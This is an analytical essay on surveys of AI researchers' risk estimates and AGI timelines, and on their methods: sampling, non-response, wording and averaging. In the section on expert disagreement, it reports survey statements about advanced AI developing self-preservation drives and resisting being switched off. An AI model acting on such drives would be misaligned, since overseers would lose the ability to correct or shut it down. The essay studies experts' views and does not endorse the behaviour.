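The organisers of the February 2026 summit of safety leaders asked a similar question, but with a deadline of 2100 and no mention of AI. The attendees' median answer was 25%, compared with 10% for machine-learning authors. To move from 10% to 25%, a person would need evidence about three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. To move from the bottom to the top of the middle half of the attendees' answers, a person would need evidence about six times as likely. The typical safety leader is therefore closer to the typical machine-learning author than many safety leaders are to one another.

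The two groups' estimates also overlap. Portfolio reports that 26% of the machine-learning authors put the risk at 25% or more, which makes them at least as worried as the median summit attendee. That is roughly 390 people, about twice as many as answered the 2020, 2021 and 2026 surveys of safety researchers combined. An AI researcher who puts the risk at 30% therefore doesn't necessarily work on safety.

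The groups differ more at the low end. Nearly half of the machine-learning authors gave less than 10%, while at least three-quarters of the summit attendees gave 14% or more. The authors answered 14 months before the attendees, so the gap may have changed since.

### What do machine-learning authors want done?

Most AI researchers want more safety research, and did so before the current wave of concern. In 2016, 47% thought it should have higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68% did, though its respondents reported only moderate familiarity with the subject. In December 2024, 72% of AI Impacts' respondents wanted more safety research. Respondents may have had different things in mind, since the 2021 survey's description of AI safety included making systems more robust and trustworthy, which would appeal even to people who don't worry about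 catastrophe.

Safety researchers and other AI experts disagree about slowing AI development. AI Impacts asked AI experts which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Thirty-four per cent chose a pace faster than today's, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. Only 9% chose "much slower", up from 5%. By contrast, more than 60% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's 2024 survey supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. The questions differ, and AE Studio recruited mainly through two forums where such views are common. Even so, the gap in views on slowing down looks much larger than the gap in risk estimates.

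A newer poll suggests a similar division. In early October 2026 the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 contributors to AI papers, and almost 40% thought development of the most advanced systems should slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. With so few respondents, sampling error alone could shift this figure nine or ten points either way, so it doesn't show that opinion has changed since 2024.

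Machine-learning authors also worry more about other dangers than about misaligned AI. When AI Impacts asked them about scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77% said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% said the same about a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals.

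When more than 4,000 AI researchers were asked an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk, Portfolio reports. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* likewise reports, based on one person's coding of thousands of open answers, that researchers' concerns are more varied and immediate than talk of extinction suggests. Critics of the AI Impacts surveys object to how the risk questions are framed, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* includes some of their objections. But the open answers and the surveys' risk estimates can both be accurate. A researcher who thinks extinction is 10% likely may still name disinformation as her main concern because she considers it nearly certain and can already see it happening.

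### Two views of what AI is

The AI Impacts figures don't show why safety researchers and other experts differ. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts what they believed and how much they knew about AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, along with about 100 PhD students. About 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also funded the survey.

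Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field chose the statements by using the language model Claude to extract the main objections from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. These are the average ratings for eight of the statements.

| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Standard deviation, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
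| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.19 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.32 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.31 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 1.18 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 1.07 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 1.03 |
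| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 1.13 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 1.18 |

On the first two statements, unlike in the risk estimates, the gap between safety researchers and academics is larger than the standard deviation among all respondents. On the last statement there is almost no gap.

Academics were only slightly less likely than safety researchers to expect that advanced AI systems would try to preserve themselves, but they were much more confident that people could switch such systems off. The two groups may therefore disagree less about what AI systems will try to do than about whether people will be able to stop them. Another possible crux is whether existing methods can lead to AGI, since someone who thinks AGI requires a breakthrough that hasn't happened yet has less reason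 to worry about the systems companies are building now.

These results depend on very few safety researchers, almost certainly seven, because every average in their column is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7, for example). They agreed closely about turning AI off: an average of 1.29 is possible only if at least five of the seven strongly disagreed that we can always do it. But they attended the same fellowship and have probably read the same arguments, so seven researchers from elsewhere might have agreed less.

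Field sorts the beliefs into two clusters. In the "AI as a controllable tool" view, AI systems have no goals of their own, people can switch them off, and warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. In the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" view, advanced systems develop drives for self-preservation and control, so researchers should take catastrophic risks seriously. People who held one belief in a cluster tended to hold the others, and those with the tool view tended to want AGI sooner.

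Although the beliefs fall into two clusters, the experts may not form two camps, because the same correlations would appear if experts were spread evenly between the two views. Many seem to be in between. Forty-three per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, even though they belong to opposite clusters. Such a person might think that the risk is 2%, that activists exaggerate it, and that 2% is still enough to worry about.

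### Does unfamiliarity cause scepticism?

Many of the experts knew little about AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Fifty-eight per cent were equally unfamiliar with scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Field's abstract overstates their unfamiliarity by saying that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, when that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

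Respondents less familiar with safety research were also less worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than from disagreement with its premises. If that is right, explaining the research better should make sceptics more concerned.

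But the cause could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people interested enough to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a median risk of 40–60% before it began, compared with 5% among the machine-learning authors surveyed in 2023. The event can't have caused those answers, though earlier reading may have. The safety researchers in Field's sample also contribute to the correlation, because they are very worried and know the vocabulary from their work.

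The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated is also weak. It is −0.23, so the two share only about 5% of their variance. Fifty-one per cent of respondents agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge, but only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence, so at least about one in seven must have accepted a closely related conclusion without knowing the concept.

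Field also ran an experiment, which tests cause more directly. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages, then rated the nine statements again. Three were warnings about technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about preventing misuse of AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly after reading, but not by enough to rule out chance.

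This is some evidence against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments. It isn't strong, because only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, and reading a short extract is a poor substitute for studying a subject. Some readers understood their passage and rejected it anyway. One objected to extrapolating from a graph, and pointed out that the same reasoning, applied to computer chips, implies that transistors will eventually be smaller than the shortest physically meaningful length.

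Reading and worry probably encourage each other, but the survey isn't good evidence that reading has the larger effect. A better experiment would survey a group of sceptical researchers, offer a random half of them a full course on AI safety, and survey them all again several months later.

### Frontier companies and universities

Comparing safety researchers with other AI experts can hide a division between people at the companies building the most advanced AI and people at universities. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from both groups in August and September 2025, including some from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford.

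The interviews were about AI systems automating AI research. If each generation of systems helped build a better one faster, progress could accelerate sharply, which people in the field call an intelligence explosion. Twenty of the 25 interviewees considered this automation one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They broadly expected AI agents to improve at coding and mathematics, and then to change gradually from assistants into autonomous developers of AI.

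Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at AI companies. One plausible reason is that company researchers can see what unreleased systems do, and may know how much of their own work those systems already handle. Another is that they have chosen to work on this technology and often have money invested in its success, so they may be too ready to believe that it will transform everything.

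The interviewees were a small, carefully chosen group who agreed that the danger is urgent, but they also disagreed about when AI research would be automated and how to govern it.

Portfolio notes that the AI Impacts survey probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies, because these companies publish less and less at the conferences from which it draws its sample. If company researchers expect faster progress than university researchers do, including more of them would make the survey's forecast dates earlier. It might not raise the risk estimates, though, since the OpenAI respondents in Bensinger's 2021 survey gave low ones.

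Cybernews's poll suggests that concern about self-improving AI has spread well beyond the companies. About 30% of the 103 researchers polled thought it very plausible that a system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. While 26% thought AI could already improve itself, 35% expected this to take between three and 25 years.

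### When do other experts expect AGI?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly puts the same forecasting questions to a panel of AI experts, the public, and superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions). FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the April and May 2026 round, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the expert panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

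The summit attendees' median was 2033, 17 years earlier, but part of that gap comes from different definitions of AGI. FRI's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so a single profession where AI lags could delay AGI for years. The summit organisers' definition includes physical work but requires AI to automate only 90% of roles, which allows many exceptions.

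Definitions don't explain all the differences between forecasts, however. AI Impacts asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, which sounds at least as hard as FRI's version, and its respondents gave 2042. It asked another random group from the same sample when machines would be able to do every occupation, and they gave 2098. The two groups' answers were 56 years apart even though the questions were so similar. The summit attendees and FRI's experts also answered different questions, so we can't infer much about how far they disagree from the 17-year gap between their answers.

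FRI's experts also differ widely from one another, even on a fairly precise question. In 2025, FRI asked them how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous math problems, by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, a quarter of the experts thought it about 81% likely and another quarter only about 30%.

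More concrete questions help locate the disagreement about timing. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how many hours the task takes a human expert. The best model managed about 1.5 hours when the 2026 round began. The median forecasts for the end of the year were close, at 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. But superforecasters expected models to reach eight hours in 2028, experts in 2030 and the public in 2037.

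The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. They expected the increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, a little more than one doubling, to take about eight months. The increase from 3.4 to eight hours is also a little more than one doubling, but their date of 2030 allows at least three years for it. They may have expected progress to slow sharply in 2027, or they may have answered the second question without working out what their first answer implied.

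Earlier forecasts from the panel were also too cautious. The median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and reach 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. FRI concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress on such tests. This is a good reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but programming tests can't show by how much, because FRI's definition also requires AI to outperform leading lawyers, managers and all other knowledge workers.

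## How much does it matter who is asked and who answers?

Alignment researchers have no official register, as doctors do, because the work requires no licence or particular degree, and the people who do it are scattered across companies, nonprofits and universities or work alone. Publications don't identify all of them. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts partly because people in the field discuss many of their ideas over lunch without publishing them.

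Whether someone counts as an alignment researcher also depends on what they believe. As a reader of the 2026 summit survey pointed out, people who think AGI is far away have less reason to work on AI safety, and those who worry about the harms of today's AI often call themselves AI ethicists. A survey of alignment researchers therefore leaves out many people who would give low estimates of the risk. Surveys of AI researchers in general may have the opposite problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that they may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential, and people who expect AI to be disastrous may choose not to build it.

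Researchers call the list from which they draw respondents a sampling frame. These are the main kinds in surveys about AI risk.

| Sampling frame | Example | Who is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of named organisations | Bensinger's 2021 survey | Independent researchers and staff of other organisations |
| Invited attendees | The February 2026 summit | People the organisers didn't know or didn't invite |
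| Conference authors | AI Impacts' surveys | Governance researchers, and anyone who doesn't publish at those venues |
| Forum readers | AE Studio's survey, CaML's open poll | People who avoid the forum or missed the post |
| Hand-picked panels | The Forecasting Research Institute's experts | People outside the organisers' networks |

Conference authors are the easiest group to define. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) emailed 10,550 randomly chosen authors from leading machine-learning conferences. The emails reached 9,407 of them, and 582 (6.2%) were included in the sample, so readers know what share of the people contacted is missing. But authors can qualify for this group by publishing on topics such as image recognition, without any expertise in AI takeover.

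When a survey is advertised in an open post, nobody knows how many people saw the post, so the response rate can't be calculated. This was true of *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of programmers advertised partly on Reddit, Discord and Slack, and of CaML's open poll.

Organisers who pick a panel by hand can make sure it includes different kinds of people. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, chose AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters. But a hand-picked panel may cover only the views its organisers already know about. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed the AI safety and ethics community through a conference and personal contacts, and reports that industry researchers were under-represented "relative to their influence". That phrase raises the question of whether a sample should represent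 everyone in a field or mainly the people who shape it.

### The dispute over the 2026 summit survey

The summit's organisers described their respondents as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety. One reader objected that most of them came from a single intellectual cluster, centred on effective altruism and two of its hubs, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. He guessed that this cluster represents about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. In his view, the organisers invited people partly because they shared the cluster's ideas, gave them memos by some of its most prominent members, polled them, and presented the results as the views of the field's leaders.

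One of the organisers agreed that an event about existential risk selects for such views, but thought the critic exaggerated the influence of the memos. He had run the survey partly because he kept hearing people disagree about how the field spends its resources, so he expected many attendees to have opinions already.

The complaint about memos applies mainly to the questions about priorities, since a call for more work on human takeover needn't change anyone's estimate of the overall risk. Next time, the organisers could check whether the reading affects answers by surveying a random half of the attendees before sending any out.

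A second critic thought the organiser had misunderstood the first. He listed five other clusters of people who say they care about existential risk: MIRI, Pause AI, academic machine learning, Anthropic, and a loose group, including himself, that studies multi-agent and sociopolitical safety. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

The second critic complained that any meeting this large mixes a few real thought leaders with many other people. He suggested checking whether the organisers had invited each cluster's strongest critics of the consensus, and guessed that the summit would do moderately well.

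The two complaints have different remedies. Inviting more people from the missing clusters would make the survey a better guide to what the field thinks. Keeping only the thought leaders would leave perhaps a dozen people, and someone would have to decide who they are. With so few people, reading their essays would be more useful than calculating the median of their answers.

Adding the missing clusters might not change the median much, because MIRI staff would probably raise it and academics would probably lower it. The main effect could be a wider spread of answers.

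### Weighting the camps

The mix of optimists and pessimists in a sample matters most when their answers are far apart. Suppose optimists give answers of 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 30%, and pessimists give 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%, with each answer equally common within its camp. If pessimists make up a tenth of the sample, the median is 10% and the mean is 17%. If they make up half, the median is 25% and the mean is 36%. If they make up nine-tenths, the median is 60%, six times as high as in the first sample, and the mean is 54%, although the answers within each camp are the same.

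An early survey shows the same effect with real answers. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups, conducted in 2012 and 2013. Respondents were asked to assume that machines will one day do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to say how likely this was to lead to an existential catastrophe in the long run.

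| Group | People invited | Response rate | Mean probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of conferences on AGI | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of a Greek AI association | 250 | 10% | 6% |

The more worried groups had higher response rates. The AGI attendees were 20% of the people invited but gave 42% of the answers. The mean for all respondents was 18%, but it falls to about 12% if each group is weighted by the number of people invited. That correction has a weakness too, because it uses the answers of 26 Greek researchers to represent all 250 who were invited.

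Müller and Bostrom attribute the response rates to familiarity, because people in the two conference groups had attended events that one or both of them organised, while most people in the other groups had probably never heard of them.

The right way to weight survey answers depends on what the average is for. A minister who wants to know how many specialists are worried should weight everyone equally, while a funder might give more weight to people with a good forecasting record. Publishing each camp's answers separately lets readers use either weighting.

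### How much could the missing answers change?

Bensinger surveyed about 117 people and received 44 answers. Suppose that 33 of the 44 (75%) had put the risk at 10% or more. The share among all 117 could then be anywhere from 28% (33 of 117), if none of the 73 people who didn't answer would have said the same, to 91% (106 of 117), if all of them would have. The width of this range always equals the share of people who didn't answer, so a larger survey with the same response rate wouldn't narrow it.

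The median is even less certain. More than half of the 117 didn't answer, so the median for the whole group could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

To narrow the range, we have to assume something about the missing people.

| Assumption | Share of all 117 at 10% or more |
|---|---|
| None | 28–91% |
| Those who didn't answer are no more worried than those who did | 28–75% |
| The shares in the two groups differ by at most 20 points | 63–87% |
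| Worried people were between half and twice as likely to answer as the rest | 60–86% |
| Answering had nothing to do with people's views | about 65–85% |

Even the last assumption leaves a range, because 44 people chosen at random would not match the other 73 exactly.

The fourth assumption is the most useful because we can calculate how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion. If worried people were *k* times as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share of worried people is 33 ÷ (33 + 11*k*), which falls to half only when *k* reaches 3. Among Müller and Bostrom's groups, the AGI attendees were more than six times as likely to answer as the Greek researchers, so a factor of three is possible. It seems less likely among colleagues at a few safety organisations. Bensinger checked MIRI staff, the group he most suspected of over-responding, and found that they were 15% of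 the people he contacted and only slightly more, 19%, of the respondents who named an employer. From these invented answers, we could fairly safely conclude that most of the 117 put the risk at 10% or more, but not that three-quarters did.

The 117 is approximate because a colleague at OpenAI posted the survey in an 85-person Slack channel, asked only people who fitted the description to reply, and guessed how many people fitted it. If the true total was 140, the widest range becomes 24–92%.

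### The Harvard audience

In March 2026 about 180 people attended a public talk at Harvard by Nate Soares of MIRI on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, chaired the discussion and raised counterarguments. He and Soares surveyed the audience for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They received 129 responses before the talk and 113 after it, and could match 89 people who responded both times.

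The audience's median estimate was already 40–60% before Soares spoke, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In other surveys, 70% of US voters agreed with the same statement in 2023, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinion may have shifted since those polls, but much of the gap probably comes from who chooses to attend a talk with that title.

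How much people in the audience had read about the subject doesn't seem to explain their high estimates. Before the talk, those who had read little gave much the same estimates as those who had read a great deal. The audience probably came because they were already worried, whether or not they knew the arguments.

After the talk, 29 of the 89 gave a higher estimate and six gave a lower one, and the median moved to the 60–80% band. Comparing the same people before and after partly corrects for who attended, but not for the loss of the 40 people who answered only the first time, who may have included people who were unimpressed by the talk.

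This audience of mostly non-specialists gave a median estimate about twice that of the safety leaders at the summit. People answering the Harvard question were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised their estimates. Even so, the people closest to a subject may not always be the most alarmed.

### Anonymity and payment

Anonymity only makes people more candid if they trust it and don't worry about how their answers make their community look. A researcher who answered the August 2020 survey later said he had felt uneasy about answering 65% to some questions when he expected well-regarded colleagues to answer 10%. He thought the survey was anonymous, but worried that a high number would make him or his community seem weird. He gave his real answer anyway. In conversation, he had twice caught himself stating a lower probability than usual that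 very powerful AI would arrive soon, because he expected a high one to put people off.

In a small field, organisers can often tell who gave an answer. Bensinger removed respondents' names from his data before publishing it, so at least some of them had told him who they were. Summit attendees may have been less likely to let the organisers publish numbers that were embarrassing.

Anonymity also makes it hard for readers to judge the sample, and one reader of the summit results said he gave little credence to anonymous experts. Saeri and colleagues partly avoided this problem by naming many of their panellists as co-authors or in the acknowledgements, while reporting ratings only for the group as a whole.

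Payment can give people who don't care about the subject a reason to answer. AI Impacts pays respondents $50 and sends many reminders, which in its experience roughly double a response rate of 8–9%. AE Studio instead donated to charity, which probably appealed most to people who already shared the values of the forums where it recruited. The donations may have attracted more of the same kind of people instead of balancing the sample, though nobody has tested this.

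Some people refuse on principle, and money may not persuade them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI who had spoken at one of the conferences, told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who didn't want to take part to explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as campaigns to slow AI down.

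### Finding out about the people who didn't answer

The most direct remedy for non-response is to follow up with a random sample of the people who didn't answer. Müller and Bostrom sent personal emails urging 28 of them to respond, but only three did. Two of the three were highly cited authors who expected human-level machines earlier than their group's average, so there was no sign that the majority who hadn't answered were sceptics. But the follow-up has the same problem as the original survey, because the three who replied may differ from the 25 who didn't.

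Following up with a small random sample of non-respondents can narrow the uncertainty if everyone in the sample answers. Suppose Bensinger had chosen 20 of the 73 non-respondents at random, all of them had answered, and 12 had put the risk at 10% or more. The estimated share of all 117 people who put it that high would be about 66%, with a 95% interval of roughly 54–77%. Without the follow-up, the possible range is 28–91%. Katja Grace of AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 and checking whether their answers differ from everyone else's.

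Researchers can also check the answers they have for signs of bias. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk estimate, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence against critics' suspicion that the estimates were high because worried people were keener to take part. It is weaker evidence on whether people who dismiss the whole subject stayed away, though the invitation didn't mention risk and few people stopped once they had started answering.

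AI Impacts also looked up non-respondents' backgrounds. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to answer as the average researcher, and those who did answer gave higher risk estimates, so their lower response rate reduced the overall estimate.

Researchers who know the backgrounds of everyone they invited can use them to weight the answers. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used each invited scientist's field, publications, citations, career length and previous use of AI to estimate how likely that person was to respond. Answers from scientists who were less likely to respond then count for more. If one in ten scientists with a given background responds, each respondent counts as ten. This works only if the scientists who didn't respond would have given similar answers to those with the same background who did.

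Weighting Bensinger's survey by employer wouldn't change the results much. Giving MIRI staff the 15% share they had among the people he contacted would move the mean for the second question from 40% to about 41%. Weighting would correct for differences in response rates between organisations, but it couldn't show whether the MIRI or OpenAI staff who didn't reply were more worried than their colleagues who did.

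## How much do question wording and averaging change the result?

Even if every alignment researcher answered a survey, the headline figure would depend on which outcomes the organisers counted as a catastrophe, what kind of answer they asked for and which average they reported. The best evidence about wording comes from AI Impacts, which randomly assigns published machine-learning researchers to groups that get different versions of its questions.

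### What counts as a catastrophe?

The definitions in the 2020 survey reported in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* and in Bensinger's 2021 survey covered permanent, drastic losses of the future's value. Those used by AI Impacts and the organisers of the 2026 summit covered extinction and permanent disempowerment. Here is how four imagined futures fit these definitions.

| Future | 2020 survey | Bensinger's second question | AI Impacts | 2026 summit |
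|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI kills everyone in 2060 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems take permanent control against their developers' wishes, but people live well | Only if the future is drastically worse for it | Only if the future is drastically worse for it | Probably | Probably |
| A dictator uses obedient AI to rule forever | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| An engineered virus kills everyone in 2060, with no help from AI | No | No | No | Yes |

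It is unclear whether the last two definitions cover the dictator, because nearly everyone would lose power, but to another human. This matters for the summit figures because attendees wanted more work on human takeover than on any other danger. Two attendees who both thought it 15% likely could have given answers 15 points apart if only one of them counted it.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts says her team added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to its question because it cared about any outcome that effectively ends humanity, even if some people survive. She concedes that this makes it unclear how much of the reported risk is literal extinction, and that the share may be low, because some respondents' written comments described other outcomes. "Extinction" and "disempowerment" may also bring different causes to mind. A newspaper that shortens the result to "risk of extinction" could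 therefore mislead readers about both the outcome and its cause.

Bensinger's first question, about humanity not doing enough technical safety research, was even easier to read in different ways. One reader first answered 2.5%, taking it to mean that too little of the right research would be the *main* reason for the loss. They raised this to 4% after reading Bensinger's note about ten thousand researchers working for 200 years. They still found the question odd, because researchers with that much time would notice that the biggest remaining problems weren't technical and would start doing moral philosophy and political science. The reader also took "drastically less" value to imply an existential catastrophe. Someone who also counted a pleasant future that falls far short of the best possible one could reasonably give a much higher number.

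### Asking for a year or for a probability

The survey rounds that *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* covers used two ways of asking when AI would reach a milestone. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of reaching it to be 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of reaching it within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50.

In 2023, respondents' forecasts differed depending on whether they supplied years or probabilities. Those who supplied years thought machines were 50% likely to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2040. The answers of those who supplied probabilities implied 2057. The probability format also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. If people had settled beliefs, the two formats would give the same answer. The published date of 2047 comes from combining the two groups with equal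 weight, and AI Impacts says it doesn't know which format is more accurate.

This effect is larger than the biggest change between rounds, which came between 2022 and 2023, when the combined date moved 13 years earlier. The format didn't cause that change, because AI Impacts used the same mixture of formats both times. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. A survey with a badly chosen format can still track changes in opinion if the format stays the same.

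Comparing two random groups shows how much the question format moves the average, but finding out how many people would contradict themselves requires asking each person in both formats. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* by asking participants the same questions in the first and last of five surveys, with the formats reversed. A survey of alignment researchers could do the same with dates for AGI.

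The way AI Impacts combines dates also affects the result. It fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averages the curves, and finds the year at which the average reaches 50%. The summit organisers instead took the median of the years their attendees gave. Unlike that median, the averaged curve takes into account how confident each person is. The curves also let AI Impacts include people who answered "never", whom it recorded as expecting the milestone in 100 million years, a figure that would have made a simple mean of the years absurd.

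### Every task or every occupation?

AI Impacts' respondents have always expected machines to be able to do every task decades before they can do every occupation.

| Round | Every task (50% likely) | Every occupation (50% likely) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations is strange, because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task a surgeon does, it's hard to see what would remain of the occupation. The gap was smaller in December 2024 than in any earlier round, but still very large.

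AI Impacts doesn't know why the answers about tasks and occupations differ, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests several possible reasons. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations may have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, even though they were told to consider only feasibility. They may also have pictured physical work, while people asked about tasks pictured work at a computer.

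The last explanation seems weak. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to name one they thought would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, followed by science. The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Respondents had just given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then tried to think of the hardest job to automate. Imagining what a machine would need to replace a research mathematician may well make someone more cautious about automation in general. AI Impacts could test this by asking some people for the overall date first.

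Another of the survey's methods supports the earlier dates. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level performance since they joined it, and extrapolating from those answers gave a median of 19 years. That is much closer to the 24 years for tasks than to the 93 for occupations. But the method assumes that progress continues at a constant rate, and people who misjudge future progress may also misjudge how much has already occurred.

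The summit's organisers defined AGI by roles in the economy, which is closer to the occupations wording. Their attendees might have given dates earlier than 2033 if the definition had referred to tasks.

### Four ways to ask about extinction

In 2023, every respondent was asked how good or bad the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence would be. This meant machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each respondent was then asked one of three questions about extinction.

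| Wording (shortened) | Answers | Mean | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| The long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 9% | 5% | 38% |

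AI Impacts considers these answers similar, and the medians support that. The means reveal two problems.

Extinction caused by losing control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in general. Yet the group asked about loss of control gave a mean 3.2 points higher. With samples this large, a difference of that size would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, and the 2022 round had a gap in the same direction. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. People judge an outcome to be more likely when a specific cause makes it easier to imagine.

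The mean for "extremely bad" outcomes is only a little over half the mean for the first wording. It should be at least as high, because the category is broader and respondents had to assume that the machines would exist. The most likely explanation is the format. Respondents divided 100 points among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, so every point they gave to "extremely bad" had to come from another outcome.

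Limiting the question about extinction to the next 100 years made little difference to the answers, so most respondents who worry about extinction seem to expect it within a century if it happens at all. When AI Impacts added research on biased AI systems to a list of examples of safety research, it found no effect on how much priority respondents wanted society to give safety research.

These comparisons are trustworthy because AI Impacts either assigned the versions at random or gave both to the same people. Comparing separate surveys is much harder. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* used wording almost identical to the first version in the table and got a mean of 50.5%. But its audience was self-selected, it added an assumption about AI companies, the answers came more than two years later, and people picked from ranges instead of writing a number. We therefore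 can't tell how much of the 34-point difference came from the wording.

### What do researchers name unprompted?

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey to use an open question, from University College London. The researchers emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint site. In June and July 2024, 5,318 completed the survey. The analysis covers the 4,260 of them (about 4% of those invited) who had also ticked a consent box.

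The survey included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was at 3.4%.

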